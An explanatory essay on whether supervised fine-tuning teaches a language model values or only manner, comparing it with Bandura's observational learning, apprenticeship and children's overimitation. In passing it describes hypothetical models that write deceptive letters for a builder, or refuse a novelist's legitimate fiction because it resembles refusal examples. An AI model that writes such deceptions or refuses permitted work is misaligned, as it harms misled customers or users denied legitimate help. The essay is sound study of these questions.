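# Do demonstrations teach a language model values or only manner? Fine-tuning compared with observational learning and apprenticeship

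## How a model is trained on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one of the stages in turning a language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The developer collects examples of an assistant answering well and trains the model to reproduce the responses. Each example, a prompt paired with a response, is a demonstration, and the person or program that produced the response is the demonstrator. People also learn by copying, and psychologists have studied this in children who watch an adult and apprentices who work beside a master. An apprentice can pick up how the master talks without learning what the master cares about. A model might likewise copy a demonstrator's manner without learning the values behind it. This matters because developers want an assistant that stays honest in situations that the examples don't cover.

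### From continuing documents to answering

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), a talk for a general audience, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy explains one step of this training. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. The model receives a run of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the talk's example, the token that actually came next gets 3%. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that, on the same run of text, this token gets 4% and the others slightly less. Developers repeat this step across a large body of web text (one public collection, FineWeb, holds about 15 trillion tokens) until the predictions match the statistics of the text.

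The resulting program continues documents. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or five more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to the training objective in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper introduced InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that came shortly before ChatGPT.

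In SFT, the developer continues training the model with the same algorithm but replaces the web pages with conversations, adding special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When a user later types a question, the server adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model predicts what follows. Karpathy roughly estimates that pretraining might take three months on thousands of computers, while SFT might take three hours.

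Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes after pretraining, the long phase of text prediction that produces the base model and much of its knowledge. It usually comes before reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own responses and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Both of these later stages (together, "post-training") improved people's ratings of InstructGPT. OpenAI's raters liked the raw base model, GPT-3, least. GPT-3 with a well-crafted prompt did better, the SFT model did better still, and the model that had also gone through reinforcement learning did best. Since a finished assistant combines the effects of every stage, isolating what the demonstrations contributed requires comparing the model just before SFT with the model just after it.

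### The loss, token by token

Training needs a number to push down. In SFT this number, the loss, measures how improbable the demonstration is under the model's current predictions. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, define it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference response, averaged over the dataset. A model produces a response one token at a time, so for a single demonstration the logarithm splits into a sum:

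$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is the token at position *t* in the demonstrated response, and *T* is the length of the response. The prompt supplies context but adds nothing to the loss. If the model gives the next demonstrated token a probability of 0.2, that token adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would add zero.

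Every token has the same weight in the loss. In a refusal of 60 tokens, about five might state the decision ("I can't write that"), while the other 55 make up the greeting, sympathy, explanation and offer of an alternative. If each token has a probability of 0.2, the whole response has a loss of about 97, of which the decision accounts for 8. A base model might assign the decision a lower probability than the rest. But even if the five decision tokens have a probability of only 0.01 each and the others 0.5, the decision still contributes less to the loss, at 23 compared with 38 for the rest.

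The formula has no term for importance. If a model comes to treat the decision as the most important part of the response, that has to come from something else, such as patterns across many demonstrations or what the model absorbed in pretraining. This doesn't mean that the model learns mostly phrasing. A greeting that recurs in every demonstration soon becomes predictable, and 55 tokens at a probability of 0.99 add only about half a point to the loss, so the balance between phrasing and the decision shifts during training. The text outside the decision can also convey more than style. For example, an explanation that the buyer would be misled gives the reason the assistant refused.

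The pull towards exact wording can be measured. Khan and colleagues point out that a model in training often comes to favour responses that are correct but worded differently from the reference, and that the loss then pushes it back towards the reference wording. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics problems. Over 5,000 steps, the loss on the training examples fell from 1.85 to 0.04, while the loss on held-out problems fell to 0.44 at step 1,000 and then climbed to 0.98. Accuracy in mathematics kept rising slowly, to 62.4%, but accuracy on an unrelated set of science questions dropped from 66.9% to 45.2%. This is one small model trained on one kind of problem, and mathematics is very different from manner, but it shows that a model can fit its references more closely while getting worse at an unrelated task.

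Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found a milder version of the same split. The loss of their SFT models on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because human raters preferred the answers of the overfitted models. The loss measures agreement with particular words, and it is a poor guide to what else the model has learned.

### Who the demonstrators are

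For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened them for how well they spotted harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. These contractors, called labellers, wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, some of which they had written themselves and some of which came from users of OpenAI's models. They followed written instructions, asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and tried to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues report that the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they consider high for work of this kind.

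Helpfulness sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm, as when a user asks for something dangerous. The researchers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but in the final evaluation they told the labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers really cared about. A model that perfectly absorbed the priorities behind its training data would therefore not have learned the researchers' own priorities. According to the paper, the preferences the model ended up with were those of "mostly our labelers and researchers", not any broader notion of human values.

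That was in 2022, but in his 2025 talk Karpathy said that people now rarely write the ideal response from scratch. More often a model drafts it and a person edits the draft, and the collections now contain millions of mostly synthetic conversations. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the drafting model works from a written statement of principles, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses this document to construct training data for future versions, including responses in line with its values. The practice grew out of an earlier method in which a model revises its own drafts to follow such principles.

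The demonstrator is usually a combination of people and programs. A single response may involve a model that drafted it, staff who wrote the principles, and an editor who changed a sentence. The drafting model also learned from earlier demonstrations, so a labeller who left years ago may still influence the phrasing. An apprentice has a master with a settled character, good or bad, whereas for a language model, "what the demonstrator cares about" may just be what a document prescribes, as several people and programs have interpreted it.

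### A textbook and a data labeller

In a post that the blog Limboy reproduces, Karpathy compares the whole of training to a school textbook. The exposition corresponds to pretraining, where the model takes in background knowledge. The worked problems correspond to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because an expert shows the full solution and the student imitates it. The practice problems at the end of the chapter, which come with a final answer but no solution, correspond to reinforcement learning.

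Karpathy says in his talk that a labeller writing a worked solution does not know which version would best help a model reach the answer. In his example, Emily buys three apples and two oranges for $13, each orange costs $2, and the student must find the price of an apple. The labeller can set up an equation, talk through the problem in English, or jump almost straight to $3. Karpathy explains that a written solution is meant both to reach the right answer and to present it nicely to a reader. After SFT alone, he says, the model imitates the experts "kind of blindly".

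A student who has copied only the layout of worked arithmetic solutions will get the practice problems wrong, and a teacher can detect this with an answer key. There is no such key for honesty, because a response can have the careful tone and stated reasons of an honest answer, and a reader who sees only that response cannot tell whether the model is honest or has only copied the manner.

Karpathy's other comparison, from a post of November 2024, is blunter. Someone had suggested asking an AI how to run a government, and he answered that one would really be asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". In the talk he gives the example of asking for the top five landmarks in Paris. If the question is in the training set, the reply will look much like the list a labeller compiled after perhaps twenty minutes online. If it is not, the model combines the general pattern of such lists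 (famous places that people like to visit) with its knowledge from pretraining. He grants that the labeller may be highly skilled, since companies hire experts for subjects such as programming.

Describing a chatbot's answer as "what the labeller would say" is a good way to counter mysticism about chatbots. The description works best when the training data included the question or one very like it. For a question that no labeller answered, "what the labeller would say" is a guess about which pattern the model learned from the examples, and the examples may fit several patterns.

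### Tone, rule or concern

Suppose a used-car dealer asks an assistant to write an advert for a flood-damaged car without mentioning the flood. In the demonstration, the assistant thanks the dealer for the details, declines to write an advert that would mislead a customer, and offers to write one that mentions the damage. After training on many demonstrations like this, the model declines similar requests in similar words.

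The model may have learned a polite tone, with stock refusals that appear whenever a prompt resembles the training set. It may instead have learned a rule against helping anyone cheat a customer, or a broader concern for honesty that applies to the dealer's case among others. The loss can be the same in all three cases, because each can make the demonstrated words equally probable.

A new situation can show what a model learned from the demonstrations. Suppose a builder asks for two short letters, one telling a customer that the roof has new tiles and the other telling the builder's insurer that the crew wore harnesses. Nothing in the request sounds like cheating, but the builder's notes, earlier in the prompt, record that the tiles were second-hand and that nobody had a harness. A model that learned only the tone writes both letters charmingly. A model that learned the rule against deceiving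 customers refuses to write the letter to the customer but writes the one to the insurer. A model with a concern for honesty declines to make either false claim.

This is the difference between manner and values. Manner is the surface features of a response, such as tone, format and phrasing. Values are stable dispositions to prefer some outcomes or acts over others, and they show in new situations where surface features don't indicate what to do. Researchers call situations unlike the training data out-of-distribution, and the builder's letters are a small example. The rule about customers falls between manner and values. It is more than manner because it governs what the model does, but it is narrower than what the developer presumably wanted.

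A model needs to do more than refuse to pass the test. A novelist who wants a scene in which a dealer swindles a buyer is deceiving nobody, and a model that refuses her has learned to react to the vocabulary of the examples. A model that handles the builder correctly may also have learned only a wider rule, such as never writing a false statement in a letter. Other situations can test for this, such as a false figure in a spreadsheet or a mistake by the model that only the model could report. A disposition that persisted across all these situations would meet the definition of a value, which concerns conduct and does not address inner experience.

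Ouyang and colleagues found that their InstructGPT models followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. The models had therefore learned more than the surface features of the examples. But following instructions is not the same as honesty, and the models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so demonstrations may not account for the whole result. The models also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told them to be respectful. This is limited evidence about their values, because the prompt itself asked for this behaviour.

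## What people learn by watching a model or serving an apprenticeship

Psychologists who study children have long had to distinguish the act a child copies from how the child interprets it. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, began publishing experiments on this in the early 1960s. He called the subject observational learning, in which a person picks up behaviour by watching someone else, with no reward for copying and no chance to practise. Bandura's term for the person being watched was "model", but "demonstrator" is clearer in a comparison with SFT because it avoids confusion with language models.

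### The Bobo doll experiments

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested whether children would copy an adult after the adult had gone. They studied 36 boys and 36 girls at Stanford's nursery school, aged about four on average. A third of the children watched an aggressive adult, a third watched a quiet one, and a third watched nobody. The experimenter and a teacher had rated how aggressive each child usually was, so that the groups could be matched.

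The child sat in one corner making pictures with potato prints and stickers. An adult in the opposite corner had a construction set, a mallet and a five-foot inflatable Bobo doll. With some children, the adult quietly built things and ignored the doll. With others, the adult turned on the doll after about a minute, sat on it and punched its nose, hit its head with the mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, saying things like "Pow". The researchers deliberately chose odd acts because plenty of children will punch a Bobo doll unprompted, but few will lay it on its side, sit on it and punch it in the nose. A child who did that had almost certainly copied the adult. Nobody told the children to watch, and nobody rewarded them or the adult.

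Ten minutes later, the experimenter took the child to a different building, offered some attractive toys, then withdrew them, which left every child mildly frustrated. The next room held a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet and dart guns, along with crayons, a tea set and plastic farm animals. Observers behind a one-way mirror recorded what the child did for 20 minutes. Of the 24 children who had watched the aggressive adult, 22 performed the distinctive acts. About 70% of the children in the other groups performed none of them. Roughly a third of the children who had watched the aggressive adult also repeated harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which no child in the other groups made.

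So the children had copied particular acts, but it is less clear that they had become more aggressive. Those who had seen the attack did not punch the doll or play with the guns significantly more than the others. They hit other objects with the mallet 20.0 times on average, against 13.3 for the children who had watched nobody, but that difference was not statistically significant. They did score higher on other kinds of physical and verbal aggression than the children who had watched the quiet adult. Part of this gap may be due to the quiet adult's influence, since the children who had watched him or her spent more than twice as long sitting without touching a toy as those who had watched the attack. One weakness in the scoring is that the man who played the male demonstrator scored all 72 sessions, though a second observer scored half of them and the two agreed closely.

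In a 1965 experiment, Bandura showed 66 nursery-school children a film of an adult attacking a doll. Some children saw the adult rewarded, some saw the adult punished and some saw no consequence. *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, reports that those who had seen the punishment copied fewer of the aggressive acts when the children then played freely, but that the difference between the groups disappeared once the experimenter offered stickers and juice for every act they could reproduce. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, virtually all the children could now imitate what they had seen.

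The children who held back had therefore learned as much as the rest. Bandura concluded that learning an act is separate from performing it, and that rewards and punishments mostly affect the performing. Behaviour analysts, who explain conduct by a history of reward, have disputed his account of what reward does. In a later experiment with 48 preschoolers, children did not copy a rewarded demonstrator when the rewards they saw conflicted with those they had experienced themselves.

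The 1965 result makes it hard to infer values from behaviour. A child who leaves the doll alone may dislike hitting or may expect a scolding, and a child who hits it for a sticker may just want the sticker. The children's remarks in the 1961 experiment are better evidence of their values than the scores are. After seeing an attack on a doll, one boy wanted to "sock like Al", while another child objected that ladies should act like ladies.

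A language model also learns things that it doesn't normally produce. A base model has learned a good deal about how swindlers write, and an assistant built from it may decline to write that way without having lost the ability. *Social Learning Theory* (Bandura, 1971) distinguishes examples that teach a new pattern of behaviour from examples that strengthen or weaken restraints on behaviour the observer already has. Demonstrations of refusal seem closer to the second kind. The parallel with a child is imperfect, because a child can learn a behaviour without performing it, whereas SFT acts directly on what the model produces.

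### Attention, retention, reproduction and motivation

Bandura divided observational learning into four processes: attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. A failure in any of them can explain why someone doesn't copy a demonstration. The learner first has to attend to what matters in it. The people around learners affect what conduct they can observe, and members of a delinquent gang see very different conduct every day from members of a Quaker group. The learner then has to remember the demonstration, which is easier when it is put into words. Someone who watches another person walk a route will remember it better as a series of right and left turns than as a mental picture. Reproduction requires the component skills and the physical ability to use them. A small child may know exactly how to drive a car but be too short to reach the controls.

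People need motivation to do what they have learned by watching. Texas Wesleyan University's *Psychological Explanations of Observational Learning* describes a boy whose parents bought a colourful video about using the potty. He watched it, and they discussed it with him many times. He could evidently control himself, because he would wait and demand a diaper, but he didn't want to use the potty.

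The learner's feelings about the demonstrator can also matter, although the evidence is mixed. According to Texas Wesleyan University, nursery-school children in a 1961 study by Bandura and Aletha Huston copied an adult's incidental movements and noises more when that adult had been warm to them earlier. But Bandura and colleagues report that children in the same study copied aggression equally from warm and cold adults.

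SFT has rough counterparts to some of these processes. The training algorithm processes every token of every response, so the model cannot miss part of a demonstration. Retention corresponds to changes in the model's weights, and reproduction is seldom an obstacle, since the model can output any token in its vocabulary. But SFT has no stage at which the model considers whether to use what it has learned, whereas a child, on one view of imitation, copies because it wants to.

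### From acts to rules and standards

An observer can copy a mallet blow without forming a general idea, but other experiments required one. Bandura describes a design in which a demonstrator makes up passive sentences from a set of nouns. The children later get different nouns, with the demonstrator gone, and the researcher counts how many passive sentences they produce. Because they cannot repeat the demonstrator's sentences, any increase must come from a pattern they extracted. Bandura claims that such observers behave much as the demonstrator would in situations where they never saw the demonstrator act. The builder's letters would supply the same kind of evidence about an assistant, though a preference for passive sentences is a matter of manner.

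Bandura and Frederick McDonald applied the idea to moral judgement in 1963. They used pairs of stories modelled on Jean Piaget's, in which one child does a lot of damage by accident and another does a little damage while misbehaving. Younger children tend to say that the first child is naughtier, because they judge by the damage, while older children judge by the intention. Bandura and McDonald picked children who clearly favoured one kind of judgement and had some of them listen to an adult who judged the opposite way. Many of these children adopted the adult's view and applied it to new stories after the adult had left. Praising children for the opposite judgement, without an adult example, changed their judgements much less.

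This comes closer to a value than anything in the Bobo doll studies, because the children applied a principle to cases that the adult had never discussed. In one follow-up, researchers tested children again three weeks after they had heard an adult take the opposite view, and the influence was still there. Children who had judged by damage moved towards judging by intention more readily than children moved the other way. An adult's example may therefore work best when it pushes a child in the direction the child is already developing, which a theory based on copying alone would not predict. Children also may not act on the judgments they express, since a child can say that intentions matter and still hit a brother who broke something by accident.

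Walter Mischel and Robert Liebert studied conduct in a 1966 experiment in which a child and an adult took turns at a bowling game whose scores the experimenters secretly controlled. Each could take tokens as a reward for a good score. Some adults held both themselves and the child to a strict standard, some were strict only with the child and rewarded themselves for poor scores, and some were strict only with themselves. When the children later played alone, those whose adult had been strict with both were the strictest. Those whose adult had been strict only with the child were more inclined to relax, and those whose adult had been strict only with herself mostly kept the easy standard she had allowed them. The children also tended to impose the standard they had adopted on a younger child to whom they showed the game.

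When a child passes a standard on to someone else, it suggests more than mimicry, because the child has taken the adult's role. But the children did not simply adopt what the adult cared about. When her rule for them differed from her own practice, they tended to follow whichever was more comfortable.

### When a demonstrator preaches one thing and does another

Generosity is a cleaner test, because the child gives something up under either rule. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Bryan, 1968) used 91 children and a demonstrator who either donated gift certificates to the needy or refused to. James Bryan and Nancy Walbek extended the method in *Preaching and practicing generosity* (1970). Their demonstrators gave away or kept their winnings from a game and, independently of that, spoke in favour of charity or greed, or about something neutral. The children's donations followed what the demonstrator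 did. What the demonstrator said influenced how the children talked about giving more than what they gave.

A child who watched a hypocrite could therefore learn to talk like a generous person and still behave selfishly. Here, manner separated from values in a human learner after a few minutes of watching one adult.

The evidence for this ranking is mixed. According to Florida Tech's summary, a 1975 study by J. Philippe Rushton of 140 children aged 7 to 11 also found that children who saw someone donate were more likely to donate, and that preaching worked less well. But an experiment with 54 kindergarten pupils and 54 sixth-graders found no significant effect of the demonstrator's words or actions, though the older children gave more than the younger ones.

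In *Training Charity in Children*, Bryan and Midlarsky (1967) gave 160 girls one of ten kinds of training and then offered them a chance to give up sweets. The girls gave up more when they had a warm relationship with the experimenter and she openly expressed pleasure at the sacrifice. Either one alone did no better than no training. Comparing only a model's words with her deeds would miss this effect. The girls may have learned that giving was good, or they may have wanted to please someone they liked. Many of the generosity experiments share this difficulty. The child usually gives in the same game, in the same building and soon after the demonstration, so a donation could be a copied act, like a mallet blow.

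In a chatbot's training data, preaching and practice are both text. One reply explains why honesty matters, and another declines to write a misleading letter. Since the loss has no term for importance, nothing in SFT gives deeds the extra influence they had on the children in Bryan and Walbek's study. If a dataset contained both statements in favor of honesty and dishonest letters written on request, the model could lower its loss by learning to produce each in response to the relevant prompts.

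### Learning by joining in

The experiments so far lasted minutes, whereas an apprentice spends years with the same people and does work that somebody needs. The best-known account of this is the 1991 book *Situated Learning*, by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning researcher Etienne Wenger. They describe learning as a gradual change in a person's place within a community of practice, a group of people who share a line of work or some other continuing activity. Newcomers begin with small but real jobs at the edge of the work. Lave and Wenger call this "legitimate peripheral participation", meaning that the newcomer has a recognised right to be there but not yet a central role.

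Their example of the Vai and Gola tailors in Liberia shows how apprentices can learn partly from the order of their tasks. They start with finishing a garment, such as hems and buttons, then learn to sew it together, and learn to cut the cloth last. A spoiled hem costs much less than a spoiled length of cloth. By the time an apprentice starts cutting, he has also handled many finished garments and knows what the pieces are for.

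Lave and Wenger also discuss Alcoholics Anonymous, which bears more directly on values. Newcomers hear established members tell their life stories as stories of alcoholism, and gradually learn to tell their own in the same form. Members rarely correct a newcomer outright. When their own turn comes, they build on the parts of the newcomer's account that fit. An observer could mistake the newcomer's way of talking for manner, but it comes with a new view of oneself and with giving up drink. For Lave and Wenger, the skill, the identity and the commitment develop together, so it makes little sense to ask which one the learner copied.

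Lave and Wenger's account of apprenticeship is the best candidate for explaining how people absorb what a demonstrator cares about, but it relies on the weakest kind of evidence for that purpose. It draws on ethnographies, which have no control groups, so researchers can't tell whether people who join a trade or a fellowship already lean towards its values. Placing apprentices in a workplace also doesn't guarantee that they can watch its experts. In Lave and Wenger's case of supermarket butchers, managers stationed apprentices at the wrapping machine, where they couldn't see the experienced cutters at work. Newcomers also learn a community's bad practices, such as cutting corners.

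A pupil cannot watch someone understand a page the way an apprentice tailor can watch a garment take shape. In *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, their 1989 chapter on reading, writing and mathematics, Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman therefore proposed that teachers make their thinking visible and then hand the task over step by step. The teacher first models the task by doing it while saying aloud what he or she is considering. The pupil then tries it while the teacher coaches by watching, hinting and correcting. Scaffolding is help that lets the pupil manage a task that would otherwise be too hard, such as the teacher doing one part of it. The teacher removes this help as the pupil improves, which Collins and his colleagues call fading. They also want pupils to put their own reasoning into words, compare it with an expert's and eventually set problems for themselves.

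Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown devised reciprocal teaching for poor readers. Teacher and pupils take turns leading a discussion of a passage, in which they ask questions, summarise, clear up difficulties and predict what comes next. In a pilot study with individual pupils, comprehension scores rose from about 15% to about 85% after some twenty sessions. The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld invited his students to bring him problems he had never seen, and he worked on them aloud in class, including the dead ends. The students saw how he decided that an approach was failing, which a polished solution would not have shown them.

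A demonstration in SFT usually resembles the polished solution because it gives the finished reply, though developers can also include written reasoning before the answer. Collins and his colleagues focused on skills that a teacher can check, and a comprehension score doesn't measure whether a pupil has come to care about reading.

### What SFT has in common with either

SFT corresponds only to the modelling step of apprenticeship. When the algorithm trains the model to predict the tenth token of a response, it supplies the demonstrator's first nine tokens as context, even if the model would have written something else. The algorithm corrects each prediction, but the model never writes a whole reply and gets feedback on it. An apprentice taught this way would guess each of the master's next stitches but never sew. The model practises writing whole replies in reinforcement learning, so post-training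 as a whole resembles apprenticeship more than SFT alone does.

*Social Learning* (Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) explicitly applies Bandura's scheme to language models. In the paper, "teacher" models pass on a task to a "student" model without revealing private data, such as users' text messages. They use two forms of teaching from social learning theory. In verbal instruction, the teacher writes an explanation of the task, and in live modelling, it generates examples for the student to follow. The student receives the explanation or examples in its prompt. This is not SFT, because the student's weights don't change, and without the prompt it is the same model as before.

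Their results do show how much an example can help by conveying form. On a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored zero with no examples because it didn't use the special format for marking an answer. An instruction about the format raised the score to about 16%, and a single worked example raised it to about 64%. Sixteen invented examples did as well as sixteen real ones, even though some of the invented solutions were wrong. Mohtashami and colleagues conjecture that the student relied on its own mathematical ability and took from the examples things like the format and working step by step. The experiment concerns prompts and arithmetic, so it can't establish what fine-tuning does to values, but it clearly shows that a learner can improve a great deal from examples whose content it may hardly use.

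The table compares SFT with observational learning and apprenticeship in typical cases. An apprentice with a silent or tyrannical master might do no better on some rows than a child watching a film.

| | SFT | Observational learning | Apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the demonstrator? | The developer, by choosing the training data | Often the learner, from the people around; in experiments, the researcher | The learner, the family or the master at the start; later the apprentice also watches other workers |
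| Can the learner decline to copy? | No | Yes; it can learn an act and never perform it | Yes, at the risk of losing the place |
| Does the learner practise and get correction? | No; training corrects predictions of the demonstrator's next token, never a reply of the model's own | Learning can happen without either, though practice refines a skill | Yes, on real work, from the master and from others |
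| Does the learner see consequences? | Only if the text describes them | Often, when the demonstrator meets with reward or punishment | Yes, for the master's work and for its own |
| Does the learner hear reasons? | Only if the demonstrations include them | Only if the demonstrator gives them | Often; cognitive apprenticeship requires it, while some trades leave much unsaid |

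## Why children copy useless steps, and whether fine-tuned models do

Overimitation is copying actions that don't help achieve the demonstrator's goal. For example, a child might tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid because an adult did so. Psychologists disagree about why children do this. One explanation implies that the child has learned something closer to a value, although the tap looks like pure manner because the lid comes off just as well without it.

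### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 children, aged three and four, at nurseries in Scotland. Each watched a demonstrator get a reward out of a plastic box. The demonstrator struck a bolt on top of the box with a rod, removed the bolt and pushed the rod into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier. They then opened a door at the front, inserted the rod and drew out the reward, which was food for the chimpanzees and a sticker for the children. Only the actions at the front were needed to get the reward. The study used an opaque box and a transparent one, through which observers could see the rod stop at the barrier.

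The researchers measured what share of each subject's rod insertions went into the useless top hole rather than the front one. Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box had a median of 59%, which fell to 6% when they moved to the transparent box. Chimpanzees that started with the transparent box had a median of 0%, and most of them kept ignoring the top hole when they got the opaque box. Children mostly used the top hole with both boxes. Their median rose from 71% to 80% when they moved from the opaque box to the transparent one, and from 75% to 80% when they moved the other way.

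Horner and Whiten had tried to remove any pressure to copy. In a pilot study, children had told the experimenter that the game was about copying and were eager to show her how well they could copy. So in the main experiment, she told each child to do whatever seemed necessary to get the sticker, said she wouldn't be able to see, and left the room. A hidden camera showed that the children still copied.

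The children probably knew enough to skip the useless steps. Other experiments have found that children of this age can tell which parts of a device matter, and in one of them three-year-olds left out a useless action when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, overimitation appears between 18 months and three years and increases through childhood into adulthood.

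### Mistaking the step for a cause

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that watching an adult changes what children believe about how an object works. Children can't see how many of the devices around them work, and an adult's deliberate actions are usually a good guide. Lyons and his colleagues propose that children therefore automatically treat every deliberate action on an unfamiliar object as causally necessary, even when they can see that it achieves nothing.

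If that is right, instructions shouldn't stop the copying. The researchers first trained 63 children, aged three to five, to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of familiar transparent containers, adding useless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked the children which actions he "had to do" and which were "silly", praised right answers and corrected wrong ones. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle object, again adding a useless step. He told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room.

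The children copied the useless steps on all three puzzle objects. A comparison group of 62 children had the same training but never saw anyone open the objects, and few of them touched the useless parts. On one object, the odds of operating the useless part were 147 times as high among the children who had watched as in the comparison group. On the other two, they were 22 and 5 times as high. The children who had done best in the training were as likely to copy as the rest.

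The experimenter then told each child that the study was over and gave them a prize. As the child was about to leave, he pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready for the next participant. The children used the useless step about as often as before on two of the objects. They used it less on the third, but still four times as often as children who had never watched the demonstration.

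In another experiment, he warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. This did not significantly reduce their copying of useless steps, but with so few children divided between two objects, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

Children who copied a useless step did not always copy the adult's way of doing it. One object contained a basket that the adult needlessly rotated, sometimes by an awkward handle near its axis. Of the children who saw him use that handle and copied the rotation, 78% found an easier way to do it. Lyons and his colleagues take this as a sign that the children cared about efficiency and really thought the rotation was necessary.

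Their last experiment used an object in two halves, with the useless action performed on one half and the turtle inside the other. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. When the halves stood apart, they copied it no more than children who hadn't watched. Even young infants expect objects to touch before one can move another, so the children were unlikely to believe that the action could affect the turtle across a gap. This result is the best evidence that causal beliefs affect what children copy. But Keupp and colleagues have reported that children copied useless actions at high rates even when the actions were on a physically separate part.

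Copying can also be a sensible bet. In a 2011 paper, *Children's imitation of causal action sequences is influenced by statistical and pedagogical evidence*, Daphna Buchsbaum, Alison Gopnik and colleagues modelled the child as a Bayesian learner, who starts with a guess about whether a step is necessary and revises it after seeing the step performed:

$$P(\text{necessary} \mid \text{shown}) = \frac{P(\text{shown} \mid \text{necessary})\,P(\text{necessary})}{P(\text{shown})}$$

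Suppose a child thinks there is a 10% chance that the tap is necessary, and that a competent adult always includes necessary steps and includes unnecessary ones 5% of the time. After seeing the adult tap, the child should raise that estimate to 69%. If the adult is fumbling and includes unnecessary steps half the time, the estimate should rise only to 18%. In the experiments, preschoolers watched an adult try several sequences of three actions on a toy, some of which made it play music. The children tended to copy whole sequences when the evidence suggested that every action was needed, and shorter ones when it didn't. They also copied more when the adult claimed to know how the toy worked.

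This explanation fits opaque devices better than transparent ones. If a child can see the mechanism and starts out giving a step a 1% chance of being necessary, watching a competent adult perform it raises that chance to only 17%. That may still justify a tap that takes two seconds, but the experimenter in Lyons's study had just performed useless steps on seven of the eight training containers, so he was a poor guide to what was necessary. Either the children didn't use what they knew about him, or they had some other reason to copy.

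### Copying to belong

One such reason is affiliation, as children may copy an adult to be liked, to share an activity or to avoid being left out. In a 2011 experiment by Nielsen and Blank, children saw one adult perform a useless step before getting a reward and another go straight to the reward. They copied the useless step when the adult who had performed it was present, and left it out when the efficient adult was present instead. A false belief about the mechanism can't explain this, because the children had seen the reward come out without the step.

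Affiliation doesn't easily explain why people copy useless steps when there is nobody to please. At Edinburgh Zoo, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit. As a visitor approached, a confederate posing as another visitor took a reward from the box, using both useful and useless steps. The visitors didn't know they were in an experiment, and nobody invited them to copy. Most of the children and most of the adults reproduced every useless step.

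Other results give mixed support to the idea that children overimitate to bond with the demonstrator. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight. The older ones overimitated more after watching a live demonstrator than a video, as this idea would predict. But they also overimitated more when the demonstrator made no eye contact, which the idea does not easily explain.

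According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copy kind and unkind demonstrators equally unless they know of more than one way to do the task, in which case they prefer the kind one. A child can evidently learn a method from someone without liking how that person treats others. If children copied only to affiliate, they should have copied the unkind demonstrator less even when they knew of only one way to do the task.

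### Copying what ought to be done

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Rationality of (Over)imitation*, argue that children often know a useless step does nothing for the result, but copy it because they take it to be part of how the thing is done. Kicking a ball is an inefficient way to move it when you are tidying a room. In football, though, the kick is part of what counts as scoring, so a player who throws the ball into the net hasn't scored. On this view, a child watching an adult tap a box may see the tap as either a poor way of getting a sticker or a proper part of some activity.

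In an earlier experiment, reported in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015) gave 32 preschoolers tasks that could have either meaning. One task involved finishing a jigsaw puzzle with pieces trapped under transparent cups. The experimenter demonstrated an activity with an invented name, such as "daxing", in which she performed a useless step, freed a piece and put it in the puzzle. She later asked the child either to dax or just to finish the puzzle. The children performed the useless step less often when asked just to finish the puzzle, although they had never seen anyone free a piece without it.

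In a second study, a puppet left out the useless step and still got the piece. Children criticised the puppet more when its task was to dax than when its task was to finish the puzzle. Keupp and colleagues' review gives "You have to knock!" as an example of what children call out when a puppet leaves out a knock. It is hard to explain this as a mistaken belief that the knock is needed to get the piece, because the child has just watched the puppet succeed without it. A wish to please an adult doesn't obviously explain it either, since correcting someone else's technique doesn't bring the child closer to her. We would expect children to object if they thought there was a right way to do the task and that the rule applied to everyone.

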